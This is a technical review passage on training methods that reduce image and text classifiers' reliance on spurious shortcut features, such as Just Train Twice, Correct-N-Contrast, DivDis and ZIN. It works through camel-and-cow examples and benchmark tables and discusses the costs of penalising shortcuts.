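*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) keeps the penalty on explanations but makes the explanations more dependable. These explanations are feature attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. The gradient is a simple example. The training objective discourages reliance on the marked features and encourages attributions that stay stable when the input changes slightly. Across the paper's experiments, this reduced test errors by 20% compared with the best earlier methods.

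How to measure the stability of attributions is still disputed. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, point out that the usual measures largely ignore whether the network's output has changed. An attribution may therefore look unreliable when it has correctly followed a change in the network's behaviour.

### Training alongside a model that sees only the shortcut

Marking parts of the input as irrelevant works poorly for many shortcuts in text, because a model still needs words such as "not" to understand the sentence. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) and *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) therefore leave such words visible and remove the incentive to use them as shortcuts.

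Developers first train a companion model that sees only the shortcut features, such as the presence of negation words or the number of words two sentences share. They then keep the companion fixed and train the main model so that the two make good predictions together. A common way to combine them is to multiply their probabilities, which gives the loss

$$-\log\frac{b_y\,m_y}{\sum_k b_k\,m_k},$$

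where $b_k$ and $m_k$ are the probabilities that the companion and the main model give to class $k$, and $y$ is the correct class. After training, developers discard the companion and use the main model alone.

In the animal example, the companion would receive only the ground as input and give "camel" a probability of 90% on sand. Suppose the main model starts at 50% for both animals. For a cow on sand, the combined probability of "cow" is 10%, so the main model gets a push of 0.9 towards "cow". For a camel on sand, the combined probability of "camel" is already 90%, so the push towards "camel" is only 0.1. The pushes from the 10 cows on sand and the 90 camels on sand each total 9, in opposite directions, so they cancel out. Associating sand with camels therefore wouldn't reduce the training loss, but recognising the animals' shapes would.

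The companion model already accounts for what the shortcut can predict, so the main model learns mostly from the examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Developers need to know the shortcut well enough to build a model from it, but they don't have to label groups or mark words. The training data must still contain some counterexamples. If every camel stood on sand and every cow on grass, the companion would predict every label and leave the main model almost nothing to learn.

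Both papers tested their methods on HANS, a 2019 set of sentence pairs that tests whether a model relies on words the two sentences share. Models trained with a companion were more accurate on HANS than models trained normally.

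## How can training avoid a shortcut that nobody has labelled?

Developers can use an ordinarily trained model's mistakes in place of shortcut labels, because the model tends to fail where the shortcut does. In the set of 200 photographs, a network that has learned the grass rule misclassifies exactly the 20 counterexamples. Developers can train such a reference model, list its mistakes and use the list to train a final model, without recording the ground in any photograph. This works only if the reference model relies on the shortcut. Alternatively, they can train several predictors that fit the labels in different ways, then use a few extra labels to choose one.

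### Learning from a reference model's mistakes

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning from Failure* that a correlated feature misleads a network only when it is easier to learn than the core feature. They coloured handwritten digits so that the colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the digit was right on 50% of test images with unrelated colours, compared with 96% for one trained on data without the correlation. A network trained to name the colour was right almost every time, so the digits did not mislead it. When a shortcut misled a network, the loss on images that fit the shortcut quickly fell to near zero, while the loss on counterexamples rose at first and started falling only later.

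Their method exploits this difference by training a reference network and a final network side by side. The reference network uses the loss $(1 - p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the right label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the usual gradient multiplied by $p^q$, so examples that the network already gets right count for more and its reliance on the shortcut grows. The final network gives each example the weight

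$$W = \frac{\ell_{\text{ref}}}{\ell_{\text{ref}} + \ell_{\text{final}}},$$

where the two losses are those of the reference and final networks on that example. Suppose the reference network gives a cow on grass a 90% chance of being a cow and a cow on sand 10%, while the final network still gives both 50%. The cow on sand then has a weight of 0.77 and the cow on grass 0.13. When 99.5% of the coloured digits matched, accuracy on the balanced test images rose from 35% to 63%. Group DRO, which had labels for the colours, reached 60%.

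In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a simpler procedure. They train the reference model for a limited time, so that it can't memorise the exceptions, and list the training examples it gets wrong. They then train the final model as usual, but with each listed example repeated several times. In the cow data, this amounts to reweighting the 20 counterexamples as before, but without group labels.

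In practice, the list also includes examples that fit the shortcut. On Waterbirds, it had about 260 images, including 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Some of the others were waterbirds on water, which fit the shortcut but belong to the rarer class. Removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy by six points, so part of the gain came from balancing the classes. Replacing every listed image with a random one from the same group made almost no difference, which suggests that the mix of groups mattered more than the particular images.

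Across four datasets, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. However, Liu and colleagues needed some group labels, because they chose the training settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The drop was even larger for Learning from Failure. The validation set can be small, since 119 labelled images were enough on Waterbirds, but someone has to know what the shortcut is to label them.

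Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL), use the reference model to create environments. EIIL searches for the division of the training data that maximises the IRM penalty on the reference model. If that model follows the grass rule, the ideal division puts the 180 matching photographs in one environment and the 20 counterexamples in the other. Predicting from the ground is then 100% accurate in the first environment and 0% in the second, a much larger difference than 80% against 90%. The final model trains on these environments with IRM or group DRO. On Colored MNIST, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the dataset's own environments.

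Creager and colleagues also showed that EIIL fails when the reference model learns the intended feature instead of the shortcut. When they flipped fewer than 10% of the labels in Colored MNIST instead of 25%, shape predicted the label better than colour did, and the reference model learned shape. The inferred environments then discouraged the final model from using shape, and EIIL did badly on data that ordinary training handled well.

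### Correct-N-Contrast

Just Train Twice changes how often the final model sees each example. Correct-N-Contrast, from Zhang and colleagues, also trains the model to form similar internal representations of images that share a label but differ in the shortcut, and different representations of images that share the shortcut but differ in label.

Stage one trains the reference model with a strong weight penalty or stops it early, then records its prediction for every training image. These predictions serve as guesses about the shortcut. If the model follows the grass rule, a prediction of "cow" is a guess that the background is grass, and "camel" a guess that it is sand. The guesses were right for 94.7% of the backgrounds in Waterbirds and 84.0% of the genders in CelebA. Zhang and colleagues got better results when they grouped the images by clustering the reference model's internal representations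 instead of by its predictions.

Stage two trains a new network on small batches, each built around one image, the anchor:

- The positives are $M$ images with the same label as the anchor but a different stage-one prediction.
- The negatives are $N$ images with a different label but the same stage-one prediction.

The network turns each image into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. Write $z$ for the anchor's list, $z_m^+$ for those of the positives and $z_n^-$ for those of the negatives. The contrastive loss is

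$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{e^{z\cdot z_m^+/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{z\cdot z_j^+/\tau}+\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{z\cdot z_n^-/\tau}}.$$

The product $z \cdot z_m^+$ measures similarity, from $-1$ for opposite representations to 1 for identical ones. The setting $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is low when the anchor is close to the positives and far from the negatives.

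#### One batch of cows and camels

For example, the anchor might be a photograph of a cow on grass, which the reference model classifies as a cow. The positives are then cows that it classifies as camels, which are cows on sand. The negatives are camels that it classifies as cows, which are camels on grass. With two positives and two negatives, the batch has five photographs.

Suppose the network describes each photograph with two numbers, one for the animal and one for the ground. The anchor, a cow on grass, might be $(0.6, 0.8)$, with cows on sand at $(0.6, -0.8)$ and camels on grass at $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The anchor's similarity is $0.36 - 0.64 = -0.28$ to the cows on sand and $+0.28$ to the camels on grass. With $\tau = 0.5$, the contrastive loss is 2.10. The table shows how the loss changes as the representation depends less on the ground.

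| What the representation records | Similarity to cows on sand | Similarity to camels on grass | Contrastive loss | Distance from anchor to cows on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground only | −1 | 1 | 4.71 | 2 |
| Mostly ground (0.6, 0.8) | −0.28 | 0.28 | 2.10 | 1.6 |
| Mostly animal (0.8, 0.6) | 0.28 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 1.2 |
| Animal only | 1 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 |

The program then swaps the roles, so that one of the cows on sand becomes the anchor, with cows on grass as positives and camels on sand as negatives.

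The network also has to classify the photographs, so the full objective is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{con}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{class}},$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss averaged over the batch and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Suppose the network records only the ground and gives the right label a 90% chance on the anchor and 10% on the other four photographs. Its classification loss is then 1.86, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the total is 3.29. Four of the five photographs are counterexamples, compared with one in ten in the full dataset, so the batch also rebalances the data.

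The method depends on how it picks positives and negatives. If it picked them by label alone, 90% of the cows it compared with the anchor would be on grass and 90% of the camels on sand, so the network could tell them apart by the ground. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 62.3%, about the same as for ordinary training. Their own selection rule gave 88.5%.

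#### The alignment loss and the theorem

The last column of the table is an example of what Zhang and colleagues call the alignment loss. For two groups with the same label, such as cows on grass ($G$) and cows on sand ($G'$), it is the average distance between their representations:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{|G|\,|G'|}\sum_{x\in G}\sum_{x'\in G'}\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert.$$

Here $f$ is the part of the network that produces the representation. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every class satisfies

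$$L_{\text{worst}} - L_{\text{avg}} \;\leq\; B\,C_1\,L_{\text{align}} + \max_g\, C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(k/\delta)}{n_g}}.$$

The left side is the gap between the loss on the class's worst group and the class's average loss. $B$ limits the size of the weights in the network's last layer, $C_1$ limits how fast the loss can change with the network's output, and $C_2$ is the largest possible loss. The class has $k$ groups, and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$.

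The first term comes from the distance between representations. If two cows have representations a distance $d$ apart, the last layer's outputs for them differ by at most $Bd$, so their losses differ by at most $B C_1 d$. Bringing the two groups' representations closer together therefore brings their losses closer together. The second term allows for chance in the sample.

With small groups, the second term is too large for the bound to be useful. For two groups and $\delta = 0.05$, it is $1.72\,C_2$ with 10 cows on sand, although the gap can never exceed $C_2$. It is $0.73\,C_2$ for the 56 waterbirds on land and $0.15\,C_2$ for the 1,387 blond men in CelebA. The proof also uses a sampling inequality for a network fixed in advance, whereas the real network has trained on the same images. So although the theorem explains why alignment should help, the evidence that it does comes from experiments.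 The objective also needs the classification loss, because a network that gave every image the same representation would have an alignment loss of zero but could not tell the classes apart.

#### Results

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets, including CivilComments and a set of coloured digits. CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or women correlate with toxicity. The coloured digits had a matching colour in 99.5% of the training images.

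| Worst-group accuracy | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 0.0% | 78.0% | 77.2% | 58.8% |
| EIIL | 72.8% | 77.2% | 81.7% | 67.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.5% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 77.4% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 78.5% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 69.8% |

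The largest gain was on CelebA, where Correct-N-Contrast reached 88.8%, compared with the 81.1% that Liu and colleagues had reported for Just Train Twice (81.5% in the rerun above). On average, Correct-N-Contrast was 0.9 points below group DRO. It did slightly better than group DRO on the three image datasets when it was given the true shortcut labels instead of guesses.

Wrong guesses about the shortcut can still greatly reduce accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a quarter of the true colour labels at random on the coloured digits, worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 53.2% for Correct-N-Contrast and from 78.4% to 43.6% for Just Train Twice.

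### Training predictors that disagree

A reference model's mistakes can't reveal the shortcut when the training data has no counterexamples, because the shortcut then never gives a wrong answer. Some medical data comes close to this. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors use to treat it, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain and miss untreated patients.

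Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, deal with this case by training one network with two or more output layers, called heads. Their method, DivDis, needs unlabelled images from the place where developers will use the model, and these must include some new combinations, such as cows on sand. Every head learns to fit the training labels. At the same time, a penalty discourages any two heads from giving related answers on the unlabelled images:

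$$L_{\text{MI}} = \sum_{a,b} P(\hat{y}_1 = a, \hat{y}_2 = b)\,\ln\frac{P(\hat{y}_1 = a, \hat{y}_2 = b)}{P(\hat{y}_1 = a)\,P(\hat{y}_2 = b)}.$$

The penalty is the mutual information between the two heads' answers, $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$. Suppose the unlabelled images are spread evenly over the four combinations of animal and ground. If both heads use the ground, the penalty is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If one uses the ground and the other the animal, it is zero. The penalty is also 0.69 if one head uses the ground and the other always gives the opposite answer, because each answer still determines the other. Simply rewarding disagreement would favour that pair, even though both heads depend on the ground.

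Developers then choose a head by labelling a few of the images on which the heads disagree most. One labelled image of a cow in the desert would be enough to distinguish a head that recognises the animal from one that recognises the ground. Developers can also inspect which part of an image each head responds to, which requires no new labels.

On a version of Waterbirds with no counterexamples in the training set, DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, while choosing between two independently trained networks in the same way gave 36.0%. With four labels from the new data, DivDis did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128. Its worst-group accuracy on the original CelebA was much lower, at 55.0%. Just Train Twice gets 40.6% there when its settings are chosen without group labels, and 81.1% when they are chosen with them.

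The DivDis penalty is lowest when the animal and the ground are unrelated in the new data. If only 10% of the unlabelled images were counterexamples, the correct pair of heads would have a penalty of 0.37, and a pair that disagreed arbitrarily on half of the images could have a lower one. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) try to fix this in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. The company Aligned AI part-funded the study, employs two of the researchers and has a commercial interest in the method, which has a patent pending.

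ACE asks developers for a minimum share of the new images on which the two features disagree. With 100 unlabelled images and a minimum of 10%, each training step works as follows:

1. Find the five images that the heads are most likely to classify as "cow" and "camel" respectively, and the five that they are most likely to classify the other way round.
2. Train the heads to give those answers more confidently.
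3. Leave the other 90 images out of the disagreement loss, so the heads can agree on them.

Daniels and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples in the new data across six datasets. ACE did best when the minimum was close to the true share without exceeding it, and did badly when the minimum was too high. They propose estimating the share by raising the minimum until the validation loss rises noticeably, but they used the true answers to help choose the cut-off for a noticeable rise. They also warn that heads can learn to disagree about something irrelevant while still fitting the training labels.

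### Why the data alone cannot identify the shortcut

All of these methods need some information or assumption beyond the labelled examples, and Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that this is unavoidable. Their example uses images with two features, shape and colour. Both match the label in 63.75% of the images, only colour matches in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Two different processes could have produced these data:

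- Shape determines the label, with 25% of the labels flipped at random. Colour is a shortcut that matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another.
- Colour determines the label, with 15% of the labels flipped at random. Shape is a shortcut that matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in another.

Pooling the environments in equal amounts makes the two datasets statistically identical. A training method will therefore produce the same kind of model from either one, and that model must rely on the wrong feature in at least one case. Lin and colleagues proved that any pooled dataset in their setting has a rival explanation of this type.

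They also built both datasets from handwritten digits and tested the methods on new data in which the shortcut usually pointed to the wrong label.

| Method | Test accuracy when shape is the core feature | Test accuracy when colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

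EIIL succeeded on the standard Colored MNIST only because colour was the shortcut there. Only IRM, which had the environment labels, did well on both. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives a similar proof for networks of linked points, such as molecules, and finds that two methods for inferring environments did worse than ordinary training.

Lin and colleagues suggest using information that developers often already have, such as when or where each photograph was taken. Their method learns to sort the examples into environments from this information alone. It chooses the sorting that would give separate classifiers for each environment the largest advantage over a shared one, then trains the model to remove that advantage. If cows stand on grass more often in some regions than in others, the locations would show that the ground is an unreliable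 cue for identifying cows.

The methods therefore differ in what they assume and in where their extra information comes from.

| Method | What has to be true | Extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | The shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature | Group labels for choosing settings |
| Just Train Twice | A briefly trained model fails mostly where the shortcut does | Group labels for choosing settings |
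| EIIL | The reference model relies mainly on the shortcut | Settings that worked with group labels |
| Correct-N-Contrast | The reference model's predictions track the shortcut, and every group has examples | Group labels for choosing settings |
| DivDis | The two features are roughly unrelated in the new data | Unlabelled new inputs and a few labels |
| ACE | The two features disagree on at least a stated share of the new data | Unlabelled new inputs and a few labels |
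| ZIN | The recorded information reflects how the shortcut varies | Time, place or similar records |

### Shortcuts too weak to show up in the mistakes

The assumption behind the first four methods in the table can fail on ordinary photographs. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, trained a network to tell men from women in CelebA. In their training set, 10% of the men wore glasses and none of the women did. Accuracy on women with glasses fell sharply, yet the network's early mistakes did not separate images with glasses from images without them, even when half of the men wore glasses. Most men had no glasses, so the network also had to learn other features. The training set also had no women with glasses, so a list of mistakes could not include any.

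Mulchandani and Kim then looked for the images that had taught the network the shortcut. They drew a line across 100 images, 0.2% of the training set, all from one class in a standard ten-class dataset. When these were the hardest images for the network to classify, it later assigned almost every image of another class to this class if the image had the line. When they were the easiest, it made almost none of these errors. The line adds little to training when the network can already recognise the object easily.

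This suggests the simple remedy of deleting the hardest training images from each class. In the CelebA experiment, deleting a small fraction of them greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, and it required no information about who wore glasses.

Just Train Twice does the opposite and repeats the images that a model gets wrong. Both approaches can work, because the hardest images are mostly counterexamples when a shortcut is strong, but include the images from which the model learns the shortcut when it is weak. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut may not know whether it is strong or weak. Mulchandani and Kim used group labels to decide what to delete on Waterbirds, where the shortcut is strong.

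### Finding shortcuts in text automatically

Another option is to discover the shortcut first and then use the methods for known shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this for text classifiers:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a short test that a computer can run, such as whether the second sentence contains "never".
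2. A statistical check keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. A language model rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing their meaning. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label falls, it was using the pattern.
4. The confirmed patterns divide the training data into groups, which developers can balance or use in a shortcut penalty.

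The third step matters because a classifier may not use a pattern that predicts the label. On natural language inference, the system found ten patterns, including two well-known ones, shared words and negation. BERT, an older language model that developers often fine-tune as a classifier, used nine of them, and the related model RoBERTa used six. Neither model used one particular pattern, even though it was among those most strongly linked to a label. On film reviews, the statistical check picked out words that express approval or disapproval, but rewording the reviews while keeping their meaning did not change the classifier's answers, so the system reported no shortcuts.

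Using the discovered patterns with a companion model and reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from about 52% to 65%. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava balanced the groups and retrained only the classifier's last layer, which raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work using groups that people had labelled reached 70.1%. They left Just Train Twice out of the comparison because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the training comments, too few for the method to work with.

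Here the language model supplies the extra information that Lin and colleagues showed to be necessary, by judging which patterns are superficial and whether a rewrite keeps the meaning. Those judgements are fairly reliable, and in a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label. On CivilComments, the system found patterns for six of the eight identity groups that the dataset labels, but none for men or women. It can't find shortcuts that no short test can express, such as a text's topic or style.

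## What does penalising a shortcut cost?

A model that stops using a shortcut loses whatever accuracy the shortcut contributed. It may also rely more on a different shortcut, or lose information that it needs. Developers also have to pay for labels, both to apply the penalty and to choose its strength. Adding data often has similar drawbacks, since it makes the model stop using a useful cue.

### Average accuracy

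Group DRO improves accuracy on the worst group but lowers average accuracy. The table gives the average accuracies and worst-group improvements from Sagawa and colleagues' main comparison.

| Dataset | Average, ordinary training | Average, reweighting | Average, group DRO | Worst-group gain from group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 27.7 points |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 41.1 points |
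| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 11.3 points |

On Waterbirds, much of the drop in average accuracy seems to come from the extra term that favours small groups. In a separate test, adding that term lowered it from 96.6% to 93.7%.

These averages reflect the training mix of groups, so they show what a model loses if the correlation continues to hold. In the earlier worked example, switching from the most accurate rule to a shape-only rule improves average accuracy only if counterexamples exceed about 23% of the images in use. A bird survey that photographs the same lakes every year would probably stay well below that share, so switching would lower its accuracy. Developers might still accept that loss if mistakes on the rare group were serious, such as missed diagnoses.

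The size of the loss also depends on how clearly the core feature shows the label. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained networks on images with randomised shortcuts. In one task, networks had to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border. Ordinary training reached 99.2% accuracy on average and 0% on the worst group. Randomising all four shortcuts raised the worst group to 70.9%, but networks could reach only about 73% from the animals alone, so the average had to fall by about 26 points. The other task used clear photographs of birds and a pretrained network. Ordinary training averaged 98.9%, and with the shortcuts randomised even the worst group reached 98.2%, so the average fell by at most about 0.7 points.

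Penalties are not the only methods that lower average performance. Alavi's edits to the training data also lowered it, and so does reweighting in the table above. New data can offset this loss if they also help the model learn the core feature.

Some penalties do not reduce accuracy. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied language-model agents that had learned to call a search tool in response to a superficial cue in the prompt, even for maths problems. A reward for using tools only when necessary nearly eliminated this behaviour, and accuracy was at least as high as without the cue. The problem itself shows whether a search is needed, so the agents had little need for the cue. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) suppresses a shortcut in an already trained model. On the image dataset MetaShift, mild suppression raised average accuracy and accuracy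 on every class.

A penalty may bring little benefit to offset its drawbacks when the shortcut is only weakly correlated with the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared several penalties, with and without rebalancing, on altered handwritten digits, using test data in which the correlation was reversed. The methods brought no substantial gain when up to 85% of the training examples with the shortcut had the matching label. At 95%, most methods improved AUROC by about 5 to 10 points, and at 98% the best improved it by 25 to 30. Results on chest X-rays were less regular.

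### Reliance on other shortcuts

Most tests of shortcut penalties use data with a single known shortcut, but real photographs usually contain several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that suppressing one shortcut often makes a model rely more on another.

Each picture in the UrbanCars dataset shows a car in the centre, a background behind it and another object to its right. The task is to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. The background and the object are also either urban, such as an alley and a fire hydrant, or country, such as a forest road and a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

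The table shows accuracy on the training mix of images and how many points it drops on images with an unusual background, an unusual object or both.

| Training method | Accuracy on the training mix | Drop, unusual background | Drop, unusual object | Drop, both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
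| Group DRO with object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO with both sets of labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Discarding images to balance both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With background labels only, group DRO reduced the drop for unusual backgrounds from 15.3 points to 4.2, but the drop for unusual objects more than doubled. Labelling only the objects reduced the drop for unusual objects but increased it for unusual backgrounds. Labelling both shortcuts prevented this trade-off, but performance on the training mix fell by six points. Balancing the groups by discarding images lowered performance far more, because it kept only about 1% of the training set.

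Methods that infer the shortcut from a reference model's mistakes had the same problem. After one pass through the data, an ordinarily trained network mostly followed the background, so Just Train Twice shifted reliance from the background to the object. After a second pass, the network relied less on the background and more on the object, and Just Train Twice had the opposite effect.

#### Why removing one shortcut exposes another

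When a model can use several shortcuts, it seems to split its reliance among them. *MiMu* (2025) found that a network relied less on backgrounds when the training images also had a watermark that predicted the label. Removing one shortcut can then make the model rely more on another.

Alavi gives an exact account for a simple linear model. Each feature has a strength $s$, and the model classifies an image correctly if

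$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{matching}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j > 0,$$

where the sums include only the shortcuts that training has not removed. Suppose the car has strength 1 and the background and object each have strength 2. For an urban car in an alley next to a cow, the total is $1 + 2 - 2 = 1$, so the model is right. If developers remove the background shortcut, the total becomes $1 - 2 = -1$ and the model is wrong. The alley had been cancelling out the cow.

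Removing one shortcut still improves the worst case, an urban car on a forest road next to a cow, by raising the total from $-3$ to $-1$. Removing both raises it to 1. Alavi proved that in this model, removing one more shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on other groups. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern, since group DRO with background labels raised accuracy from 28.4% to 39.5% on images where both cues were unusual. Developers may not have to remove every shortcut. If the car had strength 3, removing either the background or the object would be enough to classify every combination correctly.

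Alavi also tested the theory on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark too raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. When the cat and dog pictures had eight shortcuts, randomising four of them caused a much larger drop in accuracy, of 42 points, on groups where only the other four were misleading.

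#### Added data and the proposed remedy

Adding data can also shift reliance from one shortcut to another, as it did in Alavi's experiments. Li and colleagues found other examples using ImageNet-W, a test set that exposes a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, so networks learn to associate watermarks with cartons. Putting a similar watermark on every validation image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across all the models they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 percentage points.

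They then trained networks on images repainted in different artistic styles, which reduced reliance on texture. But the watermark raised these networks' accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 after ordinary training. Training on images with replaced backgrounds also increased reliance on the watermark. This is weak evidence, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so six points is three images. A larger shift appeared in a model pretrained on 3.6 billion images, with only its last layer retrained on ImageNet. It lost 19.8 points of accuracy on artistic renditions, compared with 50.4 for a network of the same type trained only on ImageNet. But it lost 10.4 points on mismatched backgrounds, compared with 5.4 for the ImageNet-only network.

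To use Last Layer Ensemble, the remedy that Li and colleagues propose, developers make a separate set of edited images for each shortcut, such as ones with new backgrounds or added watermarks. One network extracts features from all the images, but each edited set has its own final layer, as do the unedited images. Another classifier estimates which kind of edit a new image most resembles and weights the final layers' outputs accordingly. Separate layers help because the edits can conflict; for example, repainting an image can make its watermark more prominent.

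On UrbanCars, this method kept all three drops below six points and lost less than one point on the training mix. On ImageNet, it cut the accuracy lost to watermarks from 25.4 points to 6.2 and also reduced reliance on backgrounds and texture. Developers don't have to label the shortcuts in each image, but they must know what the shortcuts are and how to edit them.

### Removing information that the model needs

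Some features that researchers call spurious are necessary for the task. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish them using two probabilities:

$$\text{PN} = P(Y_{x'} \neq y \mid X = x,\ Y = y), \qquad \text{PS} = P(Y_{x} = y \mid X \neq x,\ Y \neq y).$$

Here $X$ is the feature, $Y$ is the label, and $Y_x$ is the label the example would have if the feature had the value $x$, with everything else unchanged. The probability of necessity, PN, is the chance that changing the feature to another value, $x'$, changes the label. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the chance that adding the feature produces the label. Both are averages over the contexts in which the feature can appear.

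A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, so a model can safely ignore it. In natural language inference, the word "not" has high necessity but low sufficiency, because it means little without its context. If one sentence says a sum grows over time and another says it will not grow, they contradict each other only because of "not". A penalty that removes all information about the word also removes its combinations with other words.

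Joshi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa, using a method that repeatedly finds and removes a direction in the network's representation that predicts the feature. They first balanced the training data so that the feature no longer predicted the label. One feature was the share of words that two sentences have in common, which is often necessary for judging whether one follows from the other. After about 300 rounds, the method had removed much of this information, and accuracy on the group it affected most had fallen sharply. Removing the other feature, a pair of exclamation marks that the researchers had inserted, had little effect on accuracy.

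Tests can also exaggerate how much a model relies on a necessary feature, which may lead developers to choose too strong a penalty. RoBERTa was right on 93.6% of MultiNLI pairs and 56.2% of HANS pairs in which the two sentences shared most of their words but the second did not follow from the first. Joshi and colleagues note that the HANS pairs also use constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as some passive sentences, so a low score on HANS may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on word overlap.

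Balancing the data has less of this drawback, because the model can still combine the feature with others. But the balanced data may contain too few examples of rarer combinations, such as double negatives. Editing the data can still remove useful information, as in the earlier example where edited reviews removed the weight on "good".

In images, penalising a shortcut is often difficult because the network's representations of the shortcut and the core feature overlap. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* found that shortcut features were easier to separate in Waterbirds and MetaShift than in CelebA, where the method needed stronger suppression and worked less well. On MetaShift, very strong suppression made a different group the worst-performing one and eventually corrupted the model.

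### Leaving the shortcut in the representation

A penalty can also stop a model from predicting with a shortcut but leave the shortcut information inside the network. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) tested for this in text classifiers trained alongside a companion model. Mendelson and Belinkov froze each classifier and trained a linear probe to detect the shortcut from the classifier's representation, for example by predicting whether all the words in one sentence also appeared in the other.

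Each probe's score is its compression, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the probe's answers without the representation, divided by the number needed with it. A score of 1 means that the representation doesn't help, and higher scores mean that the shortcut is easier to extract. For a shortcut in which one sentence repeats a sequence of words from the other, BERT scored 1.9 on MultiNLI before fine-tuning and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. The most robust model scored 4.7, even though it was 57.6% accurate on HANS pairs where this shortcut is misleading, compared with 6.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

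The shortcut tended to be easier to extract from more robust models in six of the seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, all except negation on MultiNLI. Each correlation came from only six to eight models. In a more direct test, Mendelson and Belinkov increased the strength of one method, and the shortcut became easier to extract.

They note that this isn't necessarily harmful, and Joshi and colleagues offer an explanation. A model that has learned what "not good" means must represent "not" in some form, so a probe can find it. If this explanation is right, irrelevant features should behave differently, so Joshi and colleagues measured both irrelevant features and features like "not".

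| Training method | Compression for shared words (necessary) | Compression for exclamation marks (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balancing by discarding data | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Companion model, multiplying probabilities | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Companion model, reducing the weight of easy examples | 3.9 | 48.5 |

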